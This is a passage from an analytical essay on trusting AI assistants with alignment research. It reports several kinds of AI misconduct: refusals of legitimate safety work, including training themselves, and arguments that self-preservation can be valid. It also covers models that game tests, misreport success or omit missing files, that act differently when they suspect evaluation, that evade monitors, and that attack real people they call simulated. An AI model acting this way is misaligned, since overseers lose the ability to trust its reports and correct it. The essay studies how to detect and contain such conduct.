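The pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to help, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. Refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes objected that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances, or that models should be able to report wrongdoing. They also objected to helping train themselves and to changing production models without human approval, the latter a reasonable concern.

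Refusals were about as common when the research was on a different model, so the assistants don't seem to have been just protecting themselves, although they may have expected the other model to replace them. The evaluator also caused some refusals, because it was instructed to look for misalignment and sometimes made harmless tasks sound worse. In one case it turned a task about improving maths into one about training a model to solve homework problems rather than give teaching advice.

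Outside the experiment, Sonnet 4.5 declined to help the AISI team format text describing these scenarios. It also refused to edit transcripts to make the models under test report that they were in real use. It agreed after a researcher added a written explanation of why the work mattered, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 still refused.

An open refusal is far less dangerous than sabotage, because people can see it and give the work to someone else. But a refusal doesn't show whether the model would have sabotaged the task, so frequent refusals leave less evidence about the research the model is most likely to refuse. Refusals can also be easy to miss. When working alone, both models often used the tool that marks a task as finished without having attempted it. Automatic reminders sometimes got them to start after two or three rounds. A laboratory that ran hundreds of assistants and counted only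 the tasks marked as finished could record this work as done.

### When the assistant suspects a test

The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned being in a test, but AISI had no access to its reasoning. These figures count any mention of the possibility, and the model often went on to treat the situation as real.

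Souly and colleagues also showed the Claude models pairs of transcripts, one from a simulation and one from AISI staff using Claude Code for their own work, and asked them directly which was the test. When the simulated tasks were ordinary, most models did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time, so the imitation of Claude Code was convincing. But the models could pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the work was unusually sensitive and the stakes unusually high.

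An assistant's suspicion that it is being tested may matter less than it seems to. Souly and colleagues point out that an assistant that suspects a test whenever it handles sensitive research will also suspect one during real sensitive research, so its conduct in the test could still be representative. The argument is sound if the two situations look the same to the assistant. But a real project can last for months and involve systems that no evaluator model made up, which gives a capable assistant many more clues that it is not being tested.

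Souly and colleagues claim only "initial evidence" that the pre-release Opus 4.5 isn't inclined to sabotage research. They acknowledge that their tests might miss a model that sabotages only when highly confident of escaping detection or when some other trigger appears. They tested a limited set of scenarios and did not test other routes to harm, such as poisoning training data.

Their results on awareness look reassuringly low compared with more recent ones. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

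That was a different test, so the figures don't measure a trend, but they show how much evidence can be lost when an assistant suspects it is being tested. Suppose a team runs 300 scenarios and finds no sabotage. If the assistant mentions a possible test in 17.1% of them, about 249 remain, which put an upper bound of about 1.2% on its rate of sabotage when it doesn't mention a test. If it mentions one in 96%, only 12 remain, and the bound rises to about 22%. Even those 12 are doubtful evidence, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, as Anthropic found when it studied the internal activity of Opus 4.6.

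The other 288 runs are still some evidence if suspicion doesn't change what the model does. Until recently, it may not have changed most models' behaviour much. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models tended to cheat and added a line at the top saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a nearly fivefold drop is hard to explain as noise.

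Anthropic has published its own evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its conduct. The blogger cheema (2026) discusses a measure from the system card for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An AI investigator reads signs of the model's internal state, and a judge scores whether the model privately treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the system card gives little idea of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit.

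A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software belonging to real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

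Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. This seems right, because an assistant that can convince itself that real people are fake can do so outside a test as well. Good conduct by a model that suspects a test should not be given the same weight as evidence of alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the evaluation.

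### Everyday cheating

Cheating is common and varies widely between models, while sabotage remains mostly hypothetical. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

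The table shows some of the results, including several from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
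| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A safety team choosing an assistant should take differences this large seriously, but smaller ones mean less. An agent that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would average 4%, as would one that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first would be quite safe to use if researchers knew which situation to avoid, so they need the results for each scenario as well as the average.

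A low rate can also mean that a model has become good at recognising bait. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them but doesn't stop a model from noticing that it is in a test. On a benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most environments and averaged about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In the cases that the graders flagged, the model described its work falsely, giving numbers that differed from those in the code. The descriptions sounded honest, so peralice at first thought the graders had made a mistake. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a public programming task whose flaws nobody had planted. Overall, peralice thought Fable 5.2 lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5.

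These tests mostly examine one agent at a time, but laboratories increasingly run assistants in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

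The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no shared record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A low cheating rate for an assistant working alone is therefore weak evidence about a team of them, especially if they share a forum, as Anthropic's automated researchers did. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would be more sensible than just labelling them.

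### The missing file

Some misconduct is too mild for most people to call cheating. OpenAI found in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 models, which have the lowest cheating rates in the table, sometimes failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file.

In most office work this would be a nuisance, but it can ruin an experiment. For example, an assistant might be asked to compare a model that researchers have trained to be more honest with the original version. The trained model's file is missing, so the assistant loads the original in its place and compares it with itself. The report shows no difference in honesty, and the team drops a method that may have worked. A reviewer who read only the report would find nothing wrong, because every number in it is accurate.

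The same omission can make a model look safer than it is. If the missing file held the questions most likely to provoke deception, the assistant could run the rest and report a low rate of deception. It could do this without intending any harm, so it might well pass a test designed to catch saboteurs.

Failure to report an obstacle is one of the easier kinds of misconduct to measure. Researchers can remove a file, let the assistant continue, and check whether its report mentions the problem. They know in every case what the report should mention, and a hundred varied trials in which the assistant always reported the problem would support an omission rate below about 3% for obstacles of that kind. Files often go missing in real work, so a missing file gives the assistant less evidence that it is being tested.

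### Learning to please the grader

Much of this behaviour probably comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score from an automated grader. A model can score well by learning to do what its developers want, or by learning to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right things, both lead to the same behaviour, so nobody can tell from a model's behaviour which one it learned.

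Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The measure of reward-seeking is a difference between two rates:

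gap = (rate of broken promises if the grader wants the task finished) − (rate if the grader wants honesty)

The documents had to describe both parties because, when Højmark and colleagues changed only what a model believed about one of them, the model tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader's preferences might then have been trying to serve its users. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences removes that explanation. The team also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and on short programming tasks it identified the correct party each time.

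They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished and 24% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points, so it could be very honest, but only when it thought honesty would score well.

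The run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mainly programming. But they doubt that standard safety training would fix the problem, because a model that correctly guesses what the safety grader rewards will get the highest score without changing its aims.

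This is awkward for anyone who relies on conduct tests, because a conduct test is itself a kind of grader. A reward-seeking assistant would pass it for the same reason it passes everything else. Its conduct would be least predictable on research tasks that nobody can grade well, where it might produce whatever looks most convincing. The method of Højmark and colleagues is promising partly because it trains the belief into the model. A model that only read in its instructions what the grader rewards might recognise the test, as some models did.

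Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a paper by Teun van der Weij and colleagues on why reward-seeking spreads during training. The paper presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which they tested on several reinforcement learning set-ups. One of the framework's predictions is that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments.

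A trick that works on only one kind of task helps a model throughout training if that is the only kind it trains on, but in only 1% of training if it trains equally on, say, 100 kinds. Working out what the grader wants can help in all of it. Developers use varied training because it makes models more generally capable, so the assistants best suited to research may also be under the most pressure to please graders. But wanting to do what the user intends is also a general strategy, and which of the two training favors presumably depends on how often the graders are wrong.

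### How much a clean result supports

Researchers can't count on noticing sabotage in finished work. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors with AI assistance could not reliably tell sabotaged research from honest research. Researchers therefore have to rely partly on a clean conduct test, and how far they can rely on it depends on how much harm a failure would do.

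This kind of testing is more than enough for plotting scripts, literature searches and other work where mistakes do little harm. If 300 clean runs limit misconduct to 1%, a team that accepts 1,000 scripts should expect to lose at most a few hours to bad ones. For such work, how often an assistant cheats or fails to report obstacles matters more than the remote chance of sabotage, and a team could reasonably choose its assistant on that basis.

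More is at stake when an assistant runs experiments that other people will build on. A result like AISI's is a good reason to let it do this work, provided the scenarios resembled the laboratory's own projects and included teams of assistants if the laboratory uses them. Even with such a result, researchers still have reason to keep checking the work. Most of the misconduct they have observed consists of shortcuts and omissions, and they can catch many of these by redoing a random sample of the work or comparing the report with the execution logs.

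The hardest case is an assistant that helps decide whether a powerful new model is safe to release. Evaluators need to know how it behaves when it believes that the stakes are real and that nobody will find out. Tests it probably recognised provide little evidence of this, however often it passes them. Passing them mainly rules out an assistant that is careless or openly hostile, so it would be reckless to let the release depend on the assistant's honesty. But a single confirmed act of sabotage would be reason enough to take it off the work.

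## Delegating in steps

A team can build trust in an assistant gradually by giving it a little freedom, seeing how the work turns out, and then giving it more or taking some back. To do this consistently, the team has to decide beforehand which results would justify more freedom or less.

### Rules for moving up and down

The steps below combine published proposals, developers' practice and the evidence on records, checks and conduct tests. They aren't any developer's official policy.

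| Step | Evidence needed to reach it | What sends the assistant back down | What a new model version resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggests, and a person does the work | None, apart from ordinary security | Suggestions that waste more time than they save | Nothing |
| 2. Acts, and people review every output | A catch rate for the reviewers, measured with planted errors | A backlog of reviews, or a falling catch rate | The catch rate, since new errors may look different |
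| 3. Acts, and people review a random sample | A long enough record of reviewed work of the same kind | More caught errors than a limit set in advance, or a false report of success | The record |
| 4. Acts alone where people can undo its mistakes | Clean conduct tests, and a rehearsal of undoing its work | An irreversible action without permission, or evasion of a monitor | The record and the conduct tests |
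| 5. Produces evidence for a decision to release a model | Independent replication of its main results, and tests on hidden known flaws | A serious error that comes to light later, or any confirmed sabotage | Everything |

Suppose an assistant helps score transcripts for deception. At first it proposes a scoring rule and a person writes the script. Later it writes the script itself, and a person reads every line before running it. Once it has a good record, it writes scripts for dozens of experiments and people check a random quarter of them. Then it runs experiments overnight on copies of the data, and nobody looks unless something breaks. Finally, its scores appear in the case for releasing a model. An error at this last step can do much more damage, even though the assistant has no extra freedom, so people should review this work more closely than the overnight runs.

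The record has to be long enough to support a conclusion about the assistant's error rate. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, about 190 reviewed tasks without a caught error support an error rate below 2%. Requiring such a record for promotion would be harsh, because even an assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% would have less than a 50% chance of achieving it. A team could instead allow a few caught errors and require a longer record.

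Demotion should be quicker than promotion. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the AI research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe misreporting of success, and about 2% severe evasion of monitoring. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests, deleted one it couldn't convert and reported that the job was done. Others falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. A team can add an ordinary bug to the error count and carry on, but a false claim of approval is more serious because the checks behind the assistant's promotion may never have happened.

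For the same reason, the assistant shouldn't keep its own record. *ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) describes a system that stores each research claim in a ledger outside the assistant's conversation, with a status such as planned, admitted, blocked or contradicted. The assistant can add evidence but can't mark a claim as admitted. A program admits a claim only if the project contains every item on a list fixed in advance, such as a log or a run report. If a required log is missing, the claim is blocked, however well the report is written. But a log can contain wrong numbers, so the system is better at stopping unsupported claims than incorrect ones.

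A new model version may make fewer errors than the old one, but it may also make different ones, so most of the trust the old version earned does not carry over. Because the team can reuse its planted errors, its old tasks with known answers and its rehearsed method of undoing mistakes, the new version can move through the steps of delegation faster than the first one did.

### What a sample of reviews catches

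Suppose an assistant completes 1,000 tasks and makes an error in 20 of them (2%). People review a random quarter of the tasks and catch 80% of the errors in that sample. The sample contains about five errors and the reviewers catch about four, so about 16 remain. Sampling on this scale removes only a fifth of the errors, and is more useful for detecting that the assistant has got worse.

Suppose the error rate then rises to 5%, perhaps because the project has moved to unfamiliar data. For any one task, the probability that the assistant makes an error, the task is in the sample and the reviewer catches the error is:

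0.05 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.01

The first catch therefore comes after about 100 tasks on average. By then the assistant has made about five errors, and four of them have gone undetected. About one time in twenty, the team waits 300 tasks or more for the first catch.

One caught error doesn't show that the error rate has risen, because even at the old rate of 2% reviewers would catch one about every 250 tasks. The team needs to set the number of catches at which it will demote the assistant. In 1,000 tasks, it should expect about four catches if the error rate is still 2% and about ten if it has risen to 5%. If the team sets the limit at eight, it will wrongly demote an unchanged assistant about 5% of the time and miss the rise about 22% of the time. With a lower limit, it would miss fewer rises but demote more good assistants.

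All this assumes that the assistant can't predict which tasks people will review.

### Letting the stakes set the sampling rate

Reviewers catch each error with probability s × c, where s is the share of tasks they review and c is their catch rate. On average, then:

errors missed before the first catch = 1/(s × c) − 1

With s = 0.25 and c = 0.8, this gives four. The assistant's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, because a worse assistant simply makes its four undetected errors sooner. A team can therefore choose a sampling rate without knowing how good the assistant is. It only has to decide how many missed errors, m, it could tolerate before the first warning:

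s = 1/(c × (m + 1))

If 49 faulty plots would be only a nuisance, reviewing 2.5% of the plotting scripts is enough. If the team can tolerate only one missed error, it has to review 62.5% of the tasks. Even if it reviews every task, it will miss an average of 0.25 errors before the first catch. If that is still too many, the team needs a check that catches more errors.

The team can also concentrate its reviews on the tasks that matter most. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tasks feed into a safety conclusion and the other 900 are plots and summaries. With 250 reviews, people can check all 100 important tasks and a sixth of the rest. About 16 errors remain overall, but the expected number in the important tasks falls from 1.6 to 0.4. Unlike routing by the AI's confidence, this works even if that confidence doesn't predict errors. But the team has to know in advance which tasks matter, and sometimes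 a plot that seemed minor ends up supporting a major conclusion.

### Who designs the method and who checks it

*Automation collapse* (Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, 2024) classifies automation by who designs a safety method and how people check it. At level 1, people design the method and AI fills in details, for example by explaining the parts of a network one at a time. At level 2, AI designs the method and people judge it by the results of experiments. At level 3, people also examine the method itself and the AI's reasons for thinking it works. The paper sets aside a further level, at which people defer to the AI without checking.

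They argue that level 2 reduces to level 1. Suppose an assistant invents a training method, and the trained model passes every test. If the team then works out why the method is safe, it has moved to level 3. Otherwise, the team is relying on the tests to expose an unsafe model. The assistant, its working environment and the tests then amount to a safety method that people designed, which needs as much justification as any other. Before the work starts, the team should be able to explain why an unsafe result would fail the tests.

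Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures was mostly level 2, and one of its trials shows why the explanation matters. A defence against prompt injection did well on a benchmark the agents had never worked on but failed on two others. The team recognised the failure because it had more tests, not because of anything the assistant did.

*Automation collapse* also recommends asking whether less automation would be enough. If people set more of the structure themselves, the arrangement is easier to analyse and secure, and it may work with a weaker model that is less likely to be misaligned. A commenter asked why level 3 doesn't collapse in the same way, since people also need a reason to think they would reject a bad argument. The objection seems right, but it strengthens the case for caution, because the team needs evidence about its own checking however much freedom the assistant has.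 This is why the reviewers' catch rate comes so early in the ladder.

### Catching a bad model and retraining it

In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic concedes that developers may not have a confident argument for safety in time, and proposes that they audit a model at several points during training, using half a dozen or so largely independent methods. If one method produces a warning sign, the developer looks for the likely cause, rewinds the later training as far as necessary and tries again. A model that passes goes into use gradually, under monitoring, and a later warning sign restarts the process. This plan responds to a warning sign by retraining the model, whereas a demotion on the ladder takes duties away from an assistant.

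Repeating the process weakens the evidence from the audits, because every attempt gives a misaligned model another chance to pass. Suppose a misaligned model passes all the audits 2% of the time and an aligned one always passes. If half the training attempts produce an aligned model, the first pass takes about two attempts, and the model that passes has a 2% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in 100 produces an aligned model, the first pass takes about 34 attempts, and the chance of misalignment is 66%. A developer who has needed dozens of attempts should put much less trust in a pass than one who needed two.

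Anthropic makes the same point without these numbers. It suggests that a developer with excellent versions of all the audits might repeat the process thousands of times without harm, but with only two or three audits, a handful of repetitions could be too many. It also proposes that researchers who know every audit try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. Success would reveal a gap in the audits, while failure would be only indirect evidence that the audits work, because there are many possible misaligned models that the researchers didn't build. Anthropic expects the whole approach to become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people.

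### Trust limited to a stated threat

The claim that an assistant is aligned covers everything it might do. Scoped trust, which covers one kind of task and one stated threat, needs much less evidence. For example, a team might trust an assistant to look for sabotage in code that other agents have written. The team would need to know that the assistant finds planted sabotage, including kinds it hasn't seen before, and doesn't cover for the agents it is watching. It wouldn't need to know whether the assistant has good judgement about research priorities. The assistant could also be an older, weaker model than the agents it checks, if it is good enough at this task.

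Scheming is the main difficulty with trusting an assistant only for specific jobs. An assistant that secretly pursues its own aims could pass a separate test for each job, so a team needs evidence against scheming before it can rely on those tests.

Someone could go further and argue that certifying assistants as aligned is the wrong goal. Scientists accept many results that they can't check themselves, because they can question and correct the colleagues who produced them. On this view, people can safely delegate to an assistant if it handles unfamiliar cases predictably and they can find and correct its mistakes. The argument is attractive for tasks such as deciding what should count as misalignment, which have no known correct answers to check against. But researchers would still have to verify both conditions. Tests can't establish that an assistant is predictable if it behaves differently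 in situations that look like tests, and nobody can correct a mistake that stays hidden.

Anthropic's Risk Reports divide up their claims in a similar way. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one such claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That section of the August 2026 report concerns settings where sabotage would do the most harm. A conclusion about those settings provides little evidence about everyday shortcuts, such as failing to mention a missing file.

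Jurkovic and colleagues call METR's review "relatively lightweight", and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. Reviewers working under these terms can check whether an argument is coherent, but they can't independently confirm the facts behind it.

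### How much developers already delegate

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers disclose how much of their research and development is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide up computing power. 吕 (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai. The figures use a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

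In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, a person sets a high-level goal and Claude does most of the work from start to finish, while people supervise, check and make the final decision. For example, after a data pipeline fails overnight, an engineer can give Claude the error report and tell it to fix the problem. Claude finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and compares the results. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

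The scale measures who leads the work, not how carefully anyone checks it. About 30,000 agents were running at Anthropic at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions in August. Automated monitors checked every action beforehand and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. Other monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. Classifiers and a preliminary review narrowed these to about 50 for people to review. Those 50 were the cases that looked most serious, so they can't be used to estimate how much the monitors miss. People could estimate that by also reading a few hundred random transcripts that no monitor had flagged.

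According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind in October still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure doesn't show how many changes people reviewed, because someone who steers a change may not review the result, and the other 12% may still have been reviewed.

### Do human checkpoints help?

The most direct evidence comes from social science. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out complete studies using four datasets, from a modern British health database to population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In half of the 200 main runs, the model wrote its own code for the data and statistics and moved from stage to stage without approval. In the other half, fixed programs handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research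 question, the method for separating cause from correlation, and publication.

Three experts judged the results without knowing which arrangement had produced them. They found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the others. The gap was largest for the Qing-dynasty registers, at 88% versus 16%, which suggests that the safeguards help most when the material is unfamiliar to the model.

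In calculating the 16% failure rate, Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if a person refused to approve a flawed study for publication, because the checkpoint had stopped the error. This is sensible for a team that mainly wants to avoid false conclusions. But the experts judged that 35 of the 100 supervised runs lacked a credible method, so at least 19 runs had a serious defect without counting as failures. If the aim is to produce sound studies, supervised runs failed at least 35% of the time, which is still about half the rate without supervision. The blinding was probably imperfect too, since only supervised runs could end with a recorded refusal.

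One rejected study shows how the checkpoints could help. The model had tried to measure the effect of a rural health insurance scheme in China by comparing rural and urban residents. A standard statistical check showed that the two groups had already been changing differently before the scheme began, so the comparison couldn't isolate its effect. Early drafts understated this problem, but further rounds of AI review made it more explicit, and a person then declined to approve the study.

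In another 80 runs, Zhu and colleagues tested the two safeguards separately, with 20 runs for each combination:

| | With human checkpoints | Without human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs for data and statistics | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI-written code for data and statistics | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Overall, 13 of the 40 runs with checkpoints failed, compared with 21 of the 40 without. Chance alone could produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The evidence for fixed programs is firmer: 11 of the 40 runs with them failed, compared with 23 of the 40 without. A safety team with little time for review should probably start by replacing AI-written code with tested programs for repeated calculations, and have people make the decisions that no program can.

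People may also find it hard to build lasting trust through their own checking. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, April 2026) reports on 15 researchers who thought aloud while using AI to explore literature and develop ideas. Eleven had to keep rebuilding their trust by verifying the output. Ten used AI only for low-stakes tasks, and eight checked details such as names, dates and citations by hand, often more than once.

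The sessions lasted only 60 to 90 minutes and didn't involve safety research, so they can't show what effect months of recorded success would have. But the participants were working without an agreed standard of evidence. One judged an AI-supplied plot by comparing its data points and error bars with those from earlier projects. That comparison may work for an experienced researcher, but nobody else can use the result.

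### When review can't keep up

The amount of work can grow much faster than the time people have to review it. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example now completes 10,000 tasks, but the team still has time to review only 250 of them, or 2.5%. At an error rate of 2%, about 196 of the 200 errors remain, and an average of 49 get through before reviewers catch one. Hurried reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the errors in the tasks they review.

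The problem affects measuring errors less than removing them. A random sample of 250 tasks estimates the error rate almost as precisely for 10,000 tasks as for 1,000, so the team can still tell whether the assistant is getting worse. The team can also plant a few errors each week to check whether its reviewers' catch rate has fallen. But if it can't accept 196 errors, it has to limit the number of tasks or have fixed programs do more of the checking.

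Competition gives developers a reason to give assistants more responsibility before the evidence justifies it. Transformer describes the worry that if laboratories keep racing, modest AI assistance won't speed up safety research enough, and researchers will have to automate more of it. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, by which he meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. Such gains in speed are already tempting, and a developer that insists on reviewing every output gives up some of them.

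Delay also has a downside for safety, since a team that never gives a good assistant more responsibility does less safety research. This is a good reason to collect evidence sooner, but it doesn't make weak evidence stronger. If a developer writes down its thresholds for delegating more beforehand, its staff can at least see when someone lowers them.

Outsiders can help too, if they have enough access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. These terms are clearly better than those of METR's review of the August report. Anthropic also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Still, evaluators who can report a premature promotion may not be able to stop it.

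People may also lose the skill that checking requires. Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, described this problem in industrial plants in her 1983 paper "Ironies of automation", and Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* revisits it for AI. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to monitor it and step in when it fails. But people learn how to step in by doing the routine work, and they get worse at stepping in without that practice. Many of the people in the study by Gautam and colleagues had begun their doctorates before AI tools were widely available, so they could compare the tools' output with research they had done themselves. Researchers who start now may have much less research of their own to compare it with.

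A team can slow this loss by giving, say, one experiment in twenty to a person working without AI. This takes time but also produces independent results to compare with the assistant's. Planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them, if someone later tells them what they missed. Practice probably made people better fact-checkers in Google DeepMind's experiments, so regular checking can build skill as well as deplete it. These remedies work only if a person can still do some experiments alone and recognise errors once someone points them out.

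## Extending trust to uncheckable work and to the next model

In nearly every method so far, someone eventually finds out whether the assistant was right, from a score on a hidden test set or an expert's answer. Developers who want AI systems to take over alignment research will also have to rely on them when no one finds out whether they were right, or finds out too late.

That takes two extensions of trust. The first is from checkable tasks to judgements that nobody can check. For example, an assistant with a long record of writing correct evaluation code might have to judge whether the evaluations measure anything important. The second is from a trusted model to the stronger model it helps build and assess. If both extensions work, developers could start with limited trust in a weak model and end with well-founded trust in a very capable one. This bootstrapping would be sounder than the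 driver's with her fuel gauge, provided that each step has support besides the assistant's own word.

### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) makes a hopeful case by sorting research according to how people evaluate it. For some research, they only check whether a number improved. In ordinary science, they also judge whether an experiment was sound and what its results mean. These judgments are fuzzier, but people keep correcting them with further experiments and mathematics. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, gets neither kind of correction, so people have to decide by thinking and arguing, without seeing the answer. Relativity has deep concepts, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test it.

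Much alignment research is ordinary science, and experiments on AI models run faster than experiments on cells or brains. Carlsmith therefore thinks developers have a good chance of automating the ordinary science first. They could then use huge amounts of automated research to work out how to evaluate the conceptual part. Some of the experiments he proposes resemble sandwiching. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people find those they had missed. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach them with the model's help. They could also simulate a small civilisation, have assistants predict its future, and run the simulation to see which predictions came true.

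People also judge work by how somebody produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a researcher who can't check an assistant's conclusion could trust that conclusion based on how the assistant behaves when it moves from easy tasks to hard ones.

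Suppose researchers can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They could train an assistant on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to expect good work at level 3. The strength of that reason depends on how similar the step from level 1 to level 2 is to the step from level 2 to level 3. Problems at level 2 may just be longer than those at level 1, while problems at level 3 may need an idea that isn't in any textbook. Carlsmith also accepts that the method doesn't work on a scheming model, which could behave well on every problem that people can grade.

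Leike's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. He guesses that this is because the fuzzy tasks for which the team has correct labels don't benefit much from reasoning. If he is right, the tasks researchers can use to study judgement may be unlike those on which they most need help.

Carlsmith's plan still isn't circular, because its first stage relies on experiments and proofs rather than on an assistant's judgement. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI system as good at alignment research as the best human experts without a major conceptual breakthrough. But he points out that the case for trusting that system would be partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine the evidence into an estimate of risk. The plan can't eliminate this conceptual work, but it might reduce it to an amount that people could do themselves.

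### Garbage in, garbage out

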